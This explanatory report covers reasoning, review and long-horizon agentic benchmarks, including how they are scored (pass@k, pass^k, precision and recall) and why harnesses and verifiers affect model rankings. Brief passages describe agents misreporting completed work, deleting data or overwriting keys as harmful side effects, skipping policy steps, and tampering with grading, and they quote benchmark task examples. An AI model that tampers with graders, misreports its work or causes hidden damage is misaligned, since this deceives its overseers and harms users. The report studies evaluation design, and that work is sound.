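# Long-horizon agentic benchmarks and reasoning benchmarks: what each measures and why models rank differently

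## Two kinds of test and how each is scored

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them, which lets people compare systems on the same work. Most of the systems compared today are language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and respond to text with more text. Tests of earlier models mostly scored a single response to a prompt. Developers now also connect models to software that can run commands, browse the web or operate a desktop, so a test can be a task that takes hundreds of actions. The model that scores highest on one kind of test may not score highest on the other.

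Reasoning benchmarks, the older kind, are sets of questions in which the prompt (the text the model receives) contains everything needed to answer. They are graded on the final answer or proof. In an agentic benchmark, the model carries out tasks by acting in an environment, and the grade depends mainly on the state in which it leaves that environment. In a review benchmark, the model receives finished work, such as a code change, a proof or the record of another system's actions, and has to find the faults or judge the quality. Review tasks resemble reasoning questions because all the material arrives at once, but they are also relevant to agents because someone or something has to check what agents produce.

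### A question, a review and a repair

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. One question in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a ready-to-run version of the test, gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences is large enough to tell them apart. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, estimate that uncertainty, and pick the option that exceeds it. The model replies with a letter, a program compares it with the answer key, and the share of matches is the model's accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which covers the hardest 198 questions, reports 65% accuracy for experts with doctorates and, in the autumn of 2026, 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores this close to the maximum no longer separate the best models, so Epoch AI's *RIP Classic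 Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) lists the test as saturated.

Suppose a programmer submits a change to a login page, and the new code mistakenly skips the password check and lets the visitor in when the password field is empty. In a code review benchmark, the model reads the change and describes what is wrong with it. The grader then compares the model's comments with the known faults and may also count false alarms. Because the comments are free-form prose, exact text matching doesn't work, so a person or a second language model has to make the comparison using a written rubric.

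Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same bug as an example of an agent task, in which the model has to fix it. The graders run tests that submit an empty password and a missing one, and check the security log for a blocked attempt. A model could spot the bug immediately and still fail this task by editing the wrong file or breaking the login for everyone else.

In the third example, the task is to restore a web server that has gone down. On its own, a model can only write advice. To act, it needs tools, which are operations that other software performs at its request. Here the tool is a shell, the text window in which administrators type commands. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that provides the tools, passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the output. The model requests the error log, and the harness runs the command and returns the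 last lines, which show that the disk is full. The model then lists the largest folders, clears one, restarts the server and checks the home page. This loop of action and observation continues until the model reports that the job is finished or reaches a limit.

Here, an agent is the model and the harness working together. The field has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges this and defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. A run is one attempt at one task, including the full record of actions and observations. The verifier is the program, rubric or judge that determines whether the run succeeded. In the server example, it might be a short script that requests the home page and checks the reply. Terminal-Bench, a public collection of command-line tasks, provides test cases of this sort for each task.

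Such a test gives little weight to what the agent says about its own work. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Grading the end state also lets the agent reach it by any route, which is useful because two good administrators would not type the same commands. But a verifier can miss harm done along the way. An agent that freed space on the disk by deleting the customers' orders would pass a check that only loads the home page. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, partly addresses this problem by failing any run that causes incorrect effects beyond the required ones. Even a strict comparison of end states can miss a broken rule. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent could violate policy by processing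 a return without the customer's confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state.

Some sources call a run a trial, an episode or a rollout, and some call a verifier a grader. "Harness" is the most confusing term because some developers use it for the evaluation framework that launches the runs and collects the grades. In the rest of this report, it means only the software around the model.

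### What makes a task long

A task can be long-horizon in dependent steps, in human working time, in tokens or in clock time.

Dependence between steps comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a long task. In the question-and-answer section of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

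METR's own measure, the time horizon, is expressed in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For each model, it then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve for the probability of success as a function of human time, and finds the task length at which that probability is 50%. The time horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can complete with 50% probability, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. The professionals are new to each task, so their times probably exceed those of someone who already knows the project. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for the human times could change the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

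The time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take people the same time need 15 to 25. People read documents slowly, whereas an agent can load a whole file in one action.

Whether a task is longer for one model than for another depends on whether length is measured in actions or in tokens, the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. In the first results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, in 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used more tokens but took fewer actions than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra on the same tasks. Fable 5 and Sol scored within a point of each other.

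Clock time matters to anyone waiting for a result or deciding how often to check on the agent. In early 2026 Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was around 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile about 42 minutes. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, was nearly five hours. Anthropic's figure is the agent's clock time in ordinary use, with people interrupting, while METR's is the time the tasks take humans, in a test where nobody interrupts the agent. The gap therefore doesn't show that users were holding the model back sevenfold.

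### Success in one run, in some run, in every run

If the agent attempts the server repair twice, it may succeed once and fail once. Models choose their words partly at random, and a different command early on returns different output, which leads to a different next command. Each task therefore has a probability of success, p, and a single run gives little information about it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines p for a fixed agent configuration and a fixed grader. Repeating the task can change the outcome but not p, while a different agent has its own p for the same task.

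The plainest score is pass@1, the probability that one run succeeds, averaged over the tasks. On a set of questions with one answer to each, accuracy estimates the same thing. Two further measures describe what happens over several runs:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds. If the runs are independent it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs succeed. If the runs are independent it equals p^k.

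Suppose an agent succeeds at the repair 70% of the time and gets three tries, each on a fresh copy of the broken server. All three fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is about 97%. The chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. As the same agent makes more runs, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero.

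The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether anyone can discard the bad runs. Programmers adopted pass@k for code generation, where unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code works) can pick out the one working version from several. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where the same kind of request arrives repeatedly and every customer expects it to be handled correctly. pass^k also suits work on a live server, because a bad run has already affected the server by the time anyone discovers it.

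Testers don't know p, so they estimate it from n runs with c successes. Yao and colleagues give unbiased estimates for both scores. Their estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Their estimate of pass@k is one minus the same fraction computed with the n − c failures. With seven successes in ten runs, pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. Simply cubing 7/10 gives 34%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

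The order of operations matters as well. Testers have to compute pass^k for each task and then average, because a benchmark's overall pass@1 hides how the successes fall. Two imaginary agents, each tested on three tasks, show how much:

| | Success rate per run on the three tasks | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Agent B | 100%, 50%, 0% | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

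Real agents seem to be closer to B. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and varied on the rest. Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, had a pass@1 of about 61% on their retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. That drop is bad for a shop, but if the agent had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would be only about 2%. Most of the 25% must therefore have come from tasks on which the agent was nearly certain to succeed.

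Published scores are often based on less data than these definitions require. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) complains that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and seldom state how many runs they made. More runs can make the estimate of an agent's average on the benchmark's tasks as precise as needed, but those tasks are a sample of the work people care about, and repeating them does not make the sample larger.

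### What a ranking compares

Since p holds for a fixed agent, it depends on the harness as well as the model, and on the time, text and computing power the run may use. A ranking that lists only models omits the harness and this budget. In the first Terminal-Bench 3.0 results, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first with 34.4%, running in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and Fable 5 ranked second with 33.8%, running in Anthropic's, Claude Code. The 0.6-point gap is between two combinations of model and harness, and the scores don't show how either model would have done in the other's harness. Running every model in the same plain harness would remove that difference, but it wouldn't measure the performance most customers get, since they will mostly use a model in the harness that suits it. Epoch AI's tables for the previous version of the benchmark are closer to customers' use, because they list only the best combination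 for each model.

Budgets also affect scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets an eight-hour limit for every task, so an agent that would have finished in the ninth hour fails. Its maintainers treat any change to the time, processor or memory allowance as a reason to rerun everything. Cost can also separate models with tied scores. In the version 3.0 results, Sol reached its score for about 40% less money than Fable 5.

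Reasoning benchmarks are simpler in this respect, but their scores can also vary between testers. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes such differences to evaluation settings, including the wording of the prompt and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), and says testers often do not report these settings.

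The owner of the broken server still can't tell from this whether to leave the agent to work alone. METR warns that a 50% time horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate tasks shorter than that, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Given a leaderboard of each kind, the owner needs to know what each kind of test measures, why a model would rank higher on one than on the other, and what can be inferred from either score about unattended operation, in which an agent acts for long stretches with nobody approving or watching its individual actions.

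## What reasoning and review benchmarks measure

Reasoning benchmarks test the kind of thinking needed to work out why a server's disk filled up, but without a server to work on. Some of the best known are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2. They differ considerably in how much prior knowledge they require and how easy it is to guess a correct answer.

### From multiple choice to coloured grids

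GPQA Diamond tests specialist knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing scores 25%. If a solver knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is s + (1 − s)/4. Under this simplified assumption, the 65% that experts with doctorates score corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers, and GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% to knowing about 95%. A better model could gain only about seven of the 198 questions over Astra, and some of those may be defective. A score that high would typically shift by 1.3 points on a new set of 198 equally hard questions, which helps explain why the test no longer separates the best models.

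Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge of many more subjects. Its questions have final answers that a grader can check against a key. A high score requires both broad knowledge and the ability to apply it, so the total is hard to interpret. A model that scores five points higher than its predecessor may reason better, or its training data may have included more specialist texts.

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a narrower benchmark of hard mathematics problems, some of which are hidden from the public. A random guess is almost never right. Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that every answer must be a number or an object that SymPy, a software library for symbolic mathematics, can express, so that a program can check it exactly. This format excludes problems whose answer is a proof, and a correct answer in the wrong notation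 may be marked wrong. For their own 400 olympiad problems with short answers, the team used a language model to match answers, so that "all real numbers except −4" would count as equal to the same set written as two intervals. The model disagreed with human graders on 9 of 800 answers.

A deeper objection to grading only final answers is that a solver can spot a pattern and guess the right number without having an argument for it. In tests in the summer of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 73.1% on the short-answer problems and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6%. When human experts graded full proofs, GPT-5 scored higher, by 59.0% to 46.7% on a basic set of problems and by 20.0% to 18.6% on an advanced set. The basic set stops at medium olympiad difficulty, while the short-answer set goes up to the hardest level, so harder problems probably don't explain why Grok 4 scored 26 points lower on the basic proofs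 than on the short answers. Each proof set has only 30 problems, though, and the 1.4-point gap on the advanced set is too small to mean much.

ARC-AGI-2 requires almost no specialist knowledge. Each of its 120 tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which one hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. The solver must infer the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell fails the task. Of the four benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 comes closest to isolating the ability to learn a rule from a few examples.

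*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin et al., September 2026) reported ARC-AGI-2 scores of 84.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.0% for Opus 4.8 and 79.2% for GPT-5.5. Each task is worth 0.83 percentage points, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is one task. OpenAI and Anthropic both had newer models by then. The scores come from a harness that allows up to 100 model calls per task and uses some of them to decide what to try next. In a simpler harness with the same call limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8 tied at 77.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.8%. The software around the model can therefore affect scores even on a test that involves no outside tools.

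### Why the old recipe ran out

Most reasoning benchmarks follow a recipe that Epoch AI described in May 2026. The tasks are text only, which makes them cheap to produce and run. The output is easy to grade, so the designers don't need to pay judges. An expert can do each task within hours, so a few experts are enough to check the answers. Experts still beat the models, so scores have room to rise.

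Epoch AI considers the recipe obsolete because models have caught up on much of what meets all four conditions in science, mathematics and coding. For example, models improved quickly at writing proofs, even though proofs are harder to grade than answers. GPT-5 scored 20.0% on the advanced olympiad proofs in September 2025. A year later, Dahal and colleagues reported 93.3% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, using their simpler harness. Part of the rise may come from the 100 model calls, and part from the problems having been public for most of that year.

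A new benchmark, on this account, has to give up at least one of the four ingredients and accept the extra cost:

- Pictures can replace text. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40%. This was an informal trial with no proper human baseline, although the staff's own attempts suggested that people can do it in well under half an hour.
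- Tasks can be longer. Epoch AI suggests runs of strategy games, in which people improve from one game to the next, and software projects at the hard end, such as a compiler as efficient as the ones in common use. Merely feeding the model more text may not be enough. On one long-context test, the best score rose from under 40% to 80% with a single new model.
- The output can be hard to grade. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants. Epoch AI would extend this to other places where people already judge each other's work, such as conferences and law reviews.
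- The target can lie beyond human experts. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, chosen so that a program can still check a proposed solution.

Epoch AI nevertheless wants to keep reasoning tests for diagnosing failures. Complete practical tasks matter more to users, but failing one doesn't show what went wrong. An agent that fails to restore a server may have misread the error log, or it may have read the log correctly and lost track of its contents forty commands later. Giving the same model the log as a plain question helps to separate the two. If it can't answer, the reasoning is at fault. A correct answer is less informative, because the model had nothing else to keep track of while reading the log.

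For agents that make many attempts at one problem, Dahal and colleagues split the probability of success into two factors: the probability that a correct solution appears anywhere in the run, and the probability that the agent submits a correct solution if it has one. If correct solutions appear in 90% of runs and the agent submits one in 80% of those, it succeeds 72% of the time. Better problem-solving can fix only the 10% of runs in which no correct solution appears. In another 18%, the agent finds a correct solution but fails to recognise it. Review benchmarks test this ability to recognise correct work.

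### Precision, recall and the reviewer who flags everything

In a review benchmark, the model returns a verdict, a list of faults, or both. Precision is the share of the listed faults that are real, and recall is the share of the real faults that the model lists.

Suppose ten of a team's 100 code changes are faulty. A reviewer who flags all 100 catches every fault, so recall is 100%. But precision is 10%, and the team is no better off because it still has to read every change. A second reviewer flags eight changes, six of them faulty. Recall is only 60%, but precision is 75%, so each warning is worth acting on. Many benchmarks combine precision (P) and recall (R) into F1, their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.18 for the first reviewer and 0.67 for the second.

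F1 works well here only because faults are rare. If 90 of the 100 changes were faulty, flagging every change would give an F1 of 0.95. Benchmarks often contain far more faulty work than a real team would see, because testers need enough faults to measure recall. A good F1 on such a sample can therefore be close to meaningless.

### Reviewing code

A November 2026 study of AI code reviewers has this problem. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, asked three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models to accept or reject 90 patches (code changes meant to fix a reported problem). Coding agents had written the patches for the web framework Django to solve tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewing model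 could read the code and run its own tests. It worked at low, medium or high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

The counts in the study give the following precision and recall. An unreadable verdict counts as a rejection.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 18 | 2 | 33% | 90% |
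| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 29 | 2 | 53% | 94% |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 30 | 2 | 55% | 94% |
| Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 28 | 3 | 51% | 90% |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 27 | 4 | 49% | 87% |
| Reject everything | 55 | 35 | 100% | 61% |

Rejecting every patch gets an F1 of 0.76 on this sample, while Opus 5.5 at medium effort gets 0.67. To avoid rewarding blanket rejection, Shen and colleagues average the share of wrong patches rejected and the share of correct patches accepted. This average doesn't depend on the ratio of wrong to correct patches. Rejecting every patch scores 0.5, and Opus 5.5 at medium effort scores 0.74.

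Precision also depends on the share of patches that are wrong. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six of the Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. Among 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong. Opus 5.5 at medium effort would reject about 88 of those and about 48 of the 833 correct ones, so its precision would fall from 94% to about 65%. Of the patches it accepted, 91% would be correct, compared with 83% without a reviewer. These figures are rough because the false-alarm rate is based on two mistakes on 35 correct patches.

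The labels are less certain than they appear in the table. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check for something that wasn't requested in the original problem report, so some of the models' apparent misses may have been sound decisions. Without those 32, the sample is too small to show that more effort helps any of the three models. An independent check would be useful, because a Claude model made these judgements about the tests and two of the three authors work for a company whose software uses AI to review every code submission.

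The test also partly measures what the model remembers about Django. Given only the problem reports, Opus 5.5 could reproduce 67% of the lines in the official fixes that weren't already in the reports, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. It accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews where the remembered fix appeared to be decisive, compared with 46% in the others, though harder patches might account for the difference.

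Other benchmarks take their answer keys from human reviewers. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other programmers discuss before a project accepts them. Eight models found between 15% and 31% of the issues the human reviewers had raised. They did best when they saw the changed lines with a short summary. Adding more context about the surrounding code lowered all eight models' scores, even though the longest prompts were only about 500 tokens longer than the shortest. Kumar attributes the drop to the extra material diluting the model's attention.

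In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a larger set, MCR-Bench, from 2,269 review tasks in which the author revised the code in response to comments, over 3.8 rounds on average. The model has to find the defects and label each as new, still open, resolved or reappeared. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 of seven models, 0.55, with a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.63. GPT-5.2 was close behind at 0.54, with a higher precision of 0.62 and a lower recall of 0.56, so it would better suit a team that minds false alarms more than missed defects.

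MCR-Bench tests review over several rounds and includes the earlier discussion in the prompt, so the model can read about defects that reviewers have already raised and the author hasn't fixed. Its 63% recall therefore can't be compared directly with the 31% on SWE-PRBench. About 65% of the defects in MCR-Bench concern maintainability, including names, comments, layout and missing tests, and fewer than 1% concern security, so a model could have good recall here and still miss the login bug from the previous section. Human comments are also an incomplete answer key. If a model finds a real fault that the reviewers overlooked, it is counted as a false alarm.

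### Grading proofs and exam answers

People also disagree about proofs, which should be easier to judge because a proof is either valid or invalid. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, had several people grade the same work on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade in 56.2% of comparisons and came within one point in 89.6%. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic contained an error. Some were grading outside their specialty, which probably lowered agreement.

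Luong and colleagues' IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, which human experts graded as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The model is given the problem and the solution, but no reference answer or marking scheme, and has to choose the label the experts gave. The four labels are about equally common, so guessing scores about 25%. OpenAI's o3 did best in 2025, at 54.0%.

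The same team also built an automatic grader that receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 models, its average scores correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced problems. The reference material helps the grader, and averaging over 30 problems cancels many individual errors. The grader can therefore rank models well even if it judges individual proofs poorly.

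*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge a proof correctly and for the right reason. It uses 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by language models, in which experts marked which errors were fatal and which a small correction would repair. The model being tested judges each proof and explains its verdict, and a second model compares the explanation with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when the explanation also had to be right. Opus 4.8 was far more lenient, accepting 96.4% of valid proofs and rejecting 37.9% of invalid ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best combined score, 65.1 out of 100. Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were trivial to judge, so these rates probably understate how well models would do on ordinary proofs.

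How leniently a model grades depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested models as graders of two computer-science exams and varied one sentence in the prompt about how strict to be. Asking for strictness increased GPT-5.5's grading error by about 80% on one exam and by under 5% on the other. Asking GPT-5.4 for leniency cut its error by more than 40% on the first exam, because the model had been marking too low and the added leniency offset this. On the second exam, the same instruction nearly doubled its error. Someone who tests a model with one prompt on one exam could easily mistake offsetting biases for grading skill.

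The format extends to records of agent runs, in which the model has to find the step that went wrong. As in Kong and colleagues' task of finding the fatal error in a proof, the first mistake may be harmless and the one that ruins the work may come later. Reviewing a run also requires knowing what each command did to the machine, and the record may show only what the agent printed.

### Do good solvers make good reviewers?

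Reasoning and review benchmarks measure different abilities, so a model's score on one may not predict its score on the other. In 2025, Luong and colleagues tested five models on both writing and grading proofs. The proof scores here cover the advanced olympiad problems. Grading error is the average distance from the human grade as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| Model | Proof score | Grading accuracy | Grading error |
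|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |

The most accurate grader is o3, although its proof score is less than a third of the best prover's. The best prover is also the best grader when graders are ranked by how close their grades are to the human grade. Accuracy counts "almost correct" as a complete miss when the human grade is "correct", whereas distance counts it as a small mistake. Five models are too few to settle whether better provers are better graders, and three of them are Google Gemini models, as are many of the systems whose proofs they graded.

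Kong and colleagues' comparison is better controlled. Eleven entrants (ten models, one of them at two effort settings) proved theorems from 31 doctoral-level problems and judged 91 proofs of the same problems. The rank correlation between proving and overall judging was 0.21, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. With only eleven entrants, 0.21 is indistinguishable from zero. Entrants that ranked higher at proving tended to rank higher at rejecting invalid proofs (0.78) but lower at accepting valid ones (−0.49).

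Kong and colleagues take the 0.78 as a sign that catching critical errors and constructing rigorous proofs are related skills, but strictness could produce much of the same pattern. A model that rejects more proofs overall will catch more flawed ones and also wrongly reject more valid ones, whether or not it can tell them apart. GPT-5.5 fits this description. At its highest effort, it wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs on the full benchmark, 94 of them because it treated harmless omissions or choices of notation as real errors.

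They also point out that GPT-5.5 seldom makes certain errors in its own proofs but often misses them in others' proofs. Faulty reasoning and incomplete structure accounted for 30% of its failures as a prover and 88% of the invalid proofs it accepted. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the proofs under review probably just contained many such errors. Intern-S2-Preview, a much less capable model, accepted more than twice as many invalid proofs, and the same two categories made up 84% of them.

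How well a model checks an answer also depends on which model wrote it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems and had 21 of them check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Better solvers were generally more accurate checkers. But as solving ability rose, models became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

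Lu and colleagues measure a checker's practical value as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. For example, if a solver is right 60% of the time and its checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker instead accepts 70% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 6 points. In their tests, gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family.

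They suspect that newer models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases may be a stylistic habit, so the count supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The largest models in the study had 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and current leading models may behave differently.

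Dahal and colleagues found a case where self-review worked well. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at the end of each olympiad proof, it ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. When the same model assessed the candidate proofs in a separate stage of the run, it did so 88% of the time. That stage could look back at earlier work, whereas Lu and colleagues' checkers gave one verdict on one answer. A review score therefore measures a model using a particular reviewing procedure, much as an agentic score measures a model in a particular harness.

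Problem difficulty may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that solving ability predicted checking ability best on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, checking stopped improving as solving ability rose, and on easy ones, strong models with similar solving ability still differed widely in how well they checked. A reasoning score therefore gives some indication of which models will review well, but it is least useful on hard problems, where a team would especially want that guidance.

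### Consequences, missing information and recovery

A wrong answer on GPQA loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question, whereas a wrong command on the server changes the machine that the next command runs on. Even the more realistic review tests don't fully reproduce this. Shen and colleagues' reviewers could run programs and write files, but the test scored only their verdicts, and nobody depended on the machine. MCR-Bench takes its rounds of discussion from the historical record, so even if the model gives the author terrible advice in round two, round three contains the same revisions.

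Reasoning questions are also written as if the prompt contains everything needed to answer them. A model that replies "I need to see the disk usage first" to a multiple-choice question gets no mark, while a random guess has a one-in-four chance of getting one. On the server, asking to see the disk usage is the right first move. Review benchmarks also don't measure whether a model asks for missing information. When a problem report left it unclear whether a patch had to handle some case, the models in Shen and colleagues' study could only accept or reject the patch, though a human reviewer could have asked whoever wrote the report.

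The third omission is recovery from the model's own mistakes. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly falls for one tricky school mathematics question, and that some models suggest walking to a nearby car wash, instead of driving, to get the car cleaned. It suspects that models would catch most such slips during a larger task. A model can correct itself while it reasons towards an answer, but discarding a line of reasoning only uses some tokens. An agent that has deleted the wrong folder has to notice, work out what was in it and find a backup. The two formats don't test this kind of recovery, because neither gives the model files to change.

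## How a long agentic task is run and graded

Terminal-Bench tasks give the agent files to change. One task in the first version, released in May 2025, is the ordinary laboratory job of fitting two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, which records the intensity of the light a sample scatters. The data file lists wavelengths in nanometres, but scientists usually give the positions of Raman peaks as wavenumbers, in waves per centimetre. The agent has to notice the difference before it fits the peaks.

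### From the container to the verdict

Before each run of a task, software builds an identical container, an isolated environment that works like a small computer with its own files and programs. The agent receives a written instruction that describes the goal but not the steps.

The published Raman run used the Terminus harness, which Terminal-Bench's developers keep simple so that it doesn't favour any one model. Its only tool is a terminal window, which the model reads and sends keystrokes to.

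The agent looked for the peaks at their usual wavenumbers, although the column contained wavelengths. The fitting procedure still returned an answer, with negative peak heights and extremely large widths. The agent then said it was checking whether the results made sense, but missed these warning signs and submitted the numbers.

The agent could have kept working instead of accepting those numbers. On another task, building the Linux kernel from source, Terminus with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave up after it installed a text editor called nano and couldn't operate it properly, though it could have started again with a different tool.

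The tests run after the agent stops. Terminal-Bench's *Tutorial* gives the complete test code for an example it describes as simpler than a real task. The agent is asked to create a pair of SSH keys, two matching files that let someone log in to another computer, with no password protection, which takes only one command. The harness copies the tests into the container after the agent finishes, so the agent can't read them while it works. The tests check that both files exist, that only the owner can read and change the private key, and that everyone can read the public key but only the owner can change it.

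Each task also comes with a reference solution, which the developers run to confirm that a correct attempt passes. This shows that the task is possible, but not how long a skilled person would take or how often one would succeed.

According to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the agent gets one attempt and passes only if every test passes. In Harbor, the software that now runs the benchmark, most test scripts end by writing a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure to a file. An agent that creates both keys but lets other users read the private key gets the same 0 as an agent that does nothing.

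### What the tests leave out

The tutorial's tests never open the key files, so two empty files with the right permissions would pass. They also don't check for password protection, even though the instruction mentions it. According to a comment in the code, a real task would include further tests, such as one for the key format.

More tests can close gaps like these, but a test of the final state still doesn't distinguish an agent that ran one correct command from one that needed thirty attempts. Testers usually want this, because a good agent should be free to choose how to do the task.

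Side effects are a bigger problem. If the folder already contained a pair of keys, an agent that overwrote them would still pass. On a real administrator's computer, this could lock the owner out of every server that accepts the old key. A new container has no old keys, so the test measures whether the agent can make keys but not whether it checks before overwriting something.

Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run the agent and the tests in separate containers. At the end of a run, the harness copies the agent's output files, which include database snapshots, formal proofs, music scores and engineering designs, to the test container. This makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the grading, and it lets the maintainers regrade saved files after correcting a test. However, the tests can now check only the exported files. If an agent composed the right music score but also deleted an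 unrelated folder, the tests would not detect the deletion.

The need for a definite final state also limits which tasks can enter the benchmark. Terminal-Bench's advice to contributors includes an example of a task that is too vague. It asks for the first two levels of a Sierpinski triangle, a nested pattern of triangles, to be drawn in a text editor, but doesn't specify which characters to use, how large to make the triangles or whether to count from level zero. The advice also rules out asking for today's newspaper headline, because the right answer changes every day. Much ordinary office work is at least as vague as the triangle task, so the benchmark mostly tests work whose result someone can specify in advance.

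### When a new version needs new runs

Terminal-Bench has changed its tasks several times:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, more carefully selected tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set covering more kinds of work |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, none added |

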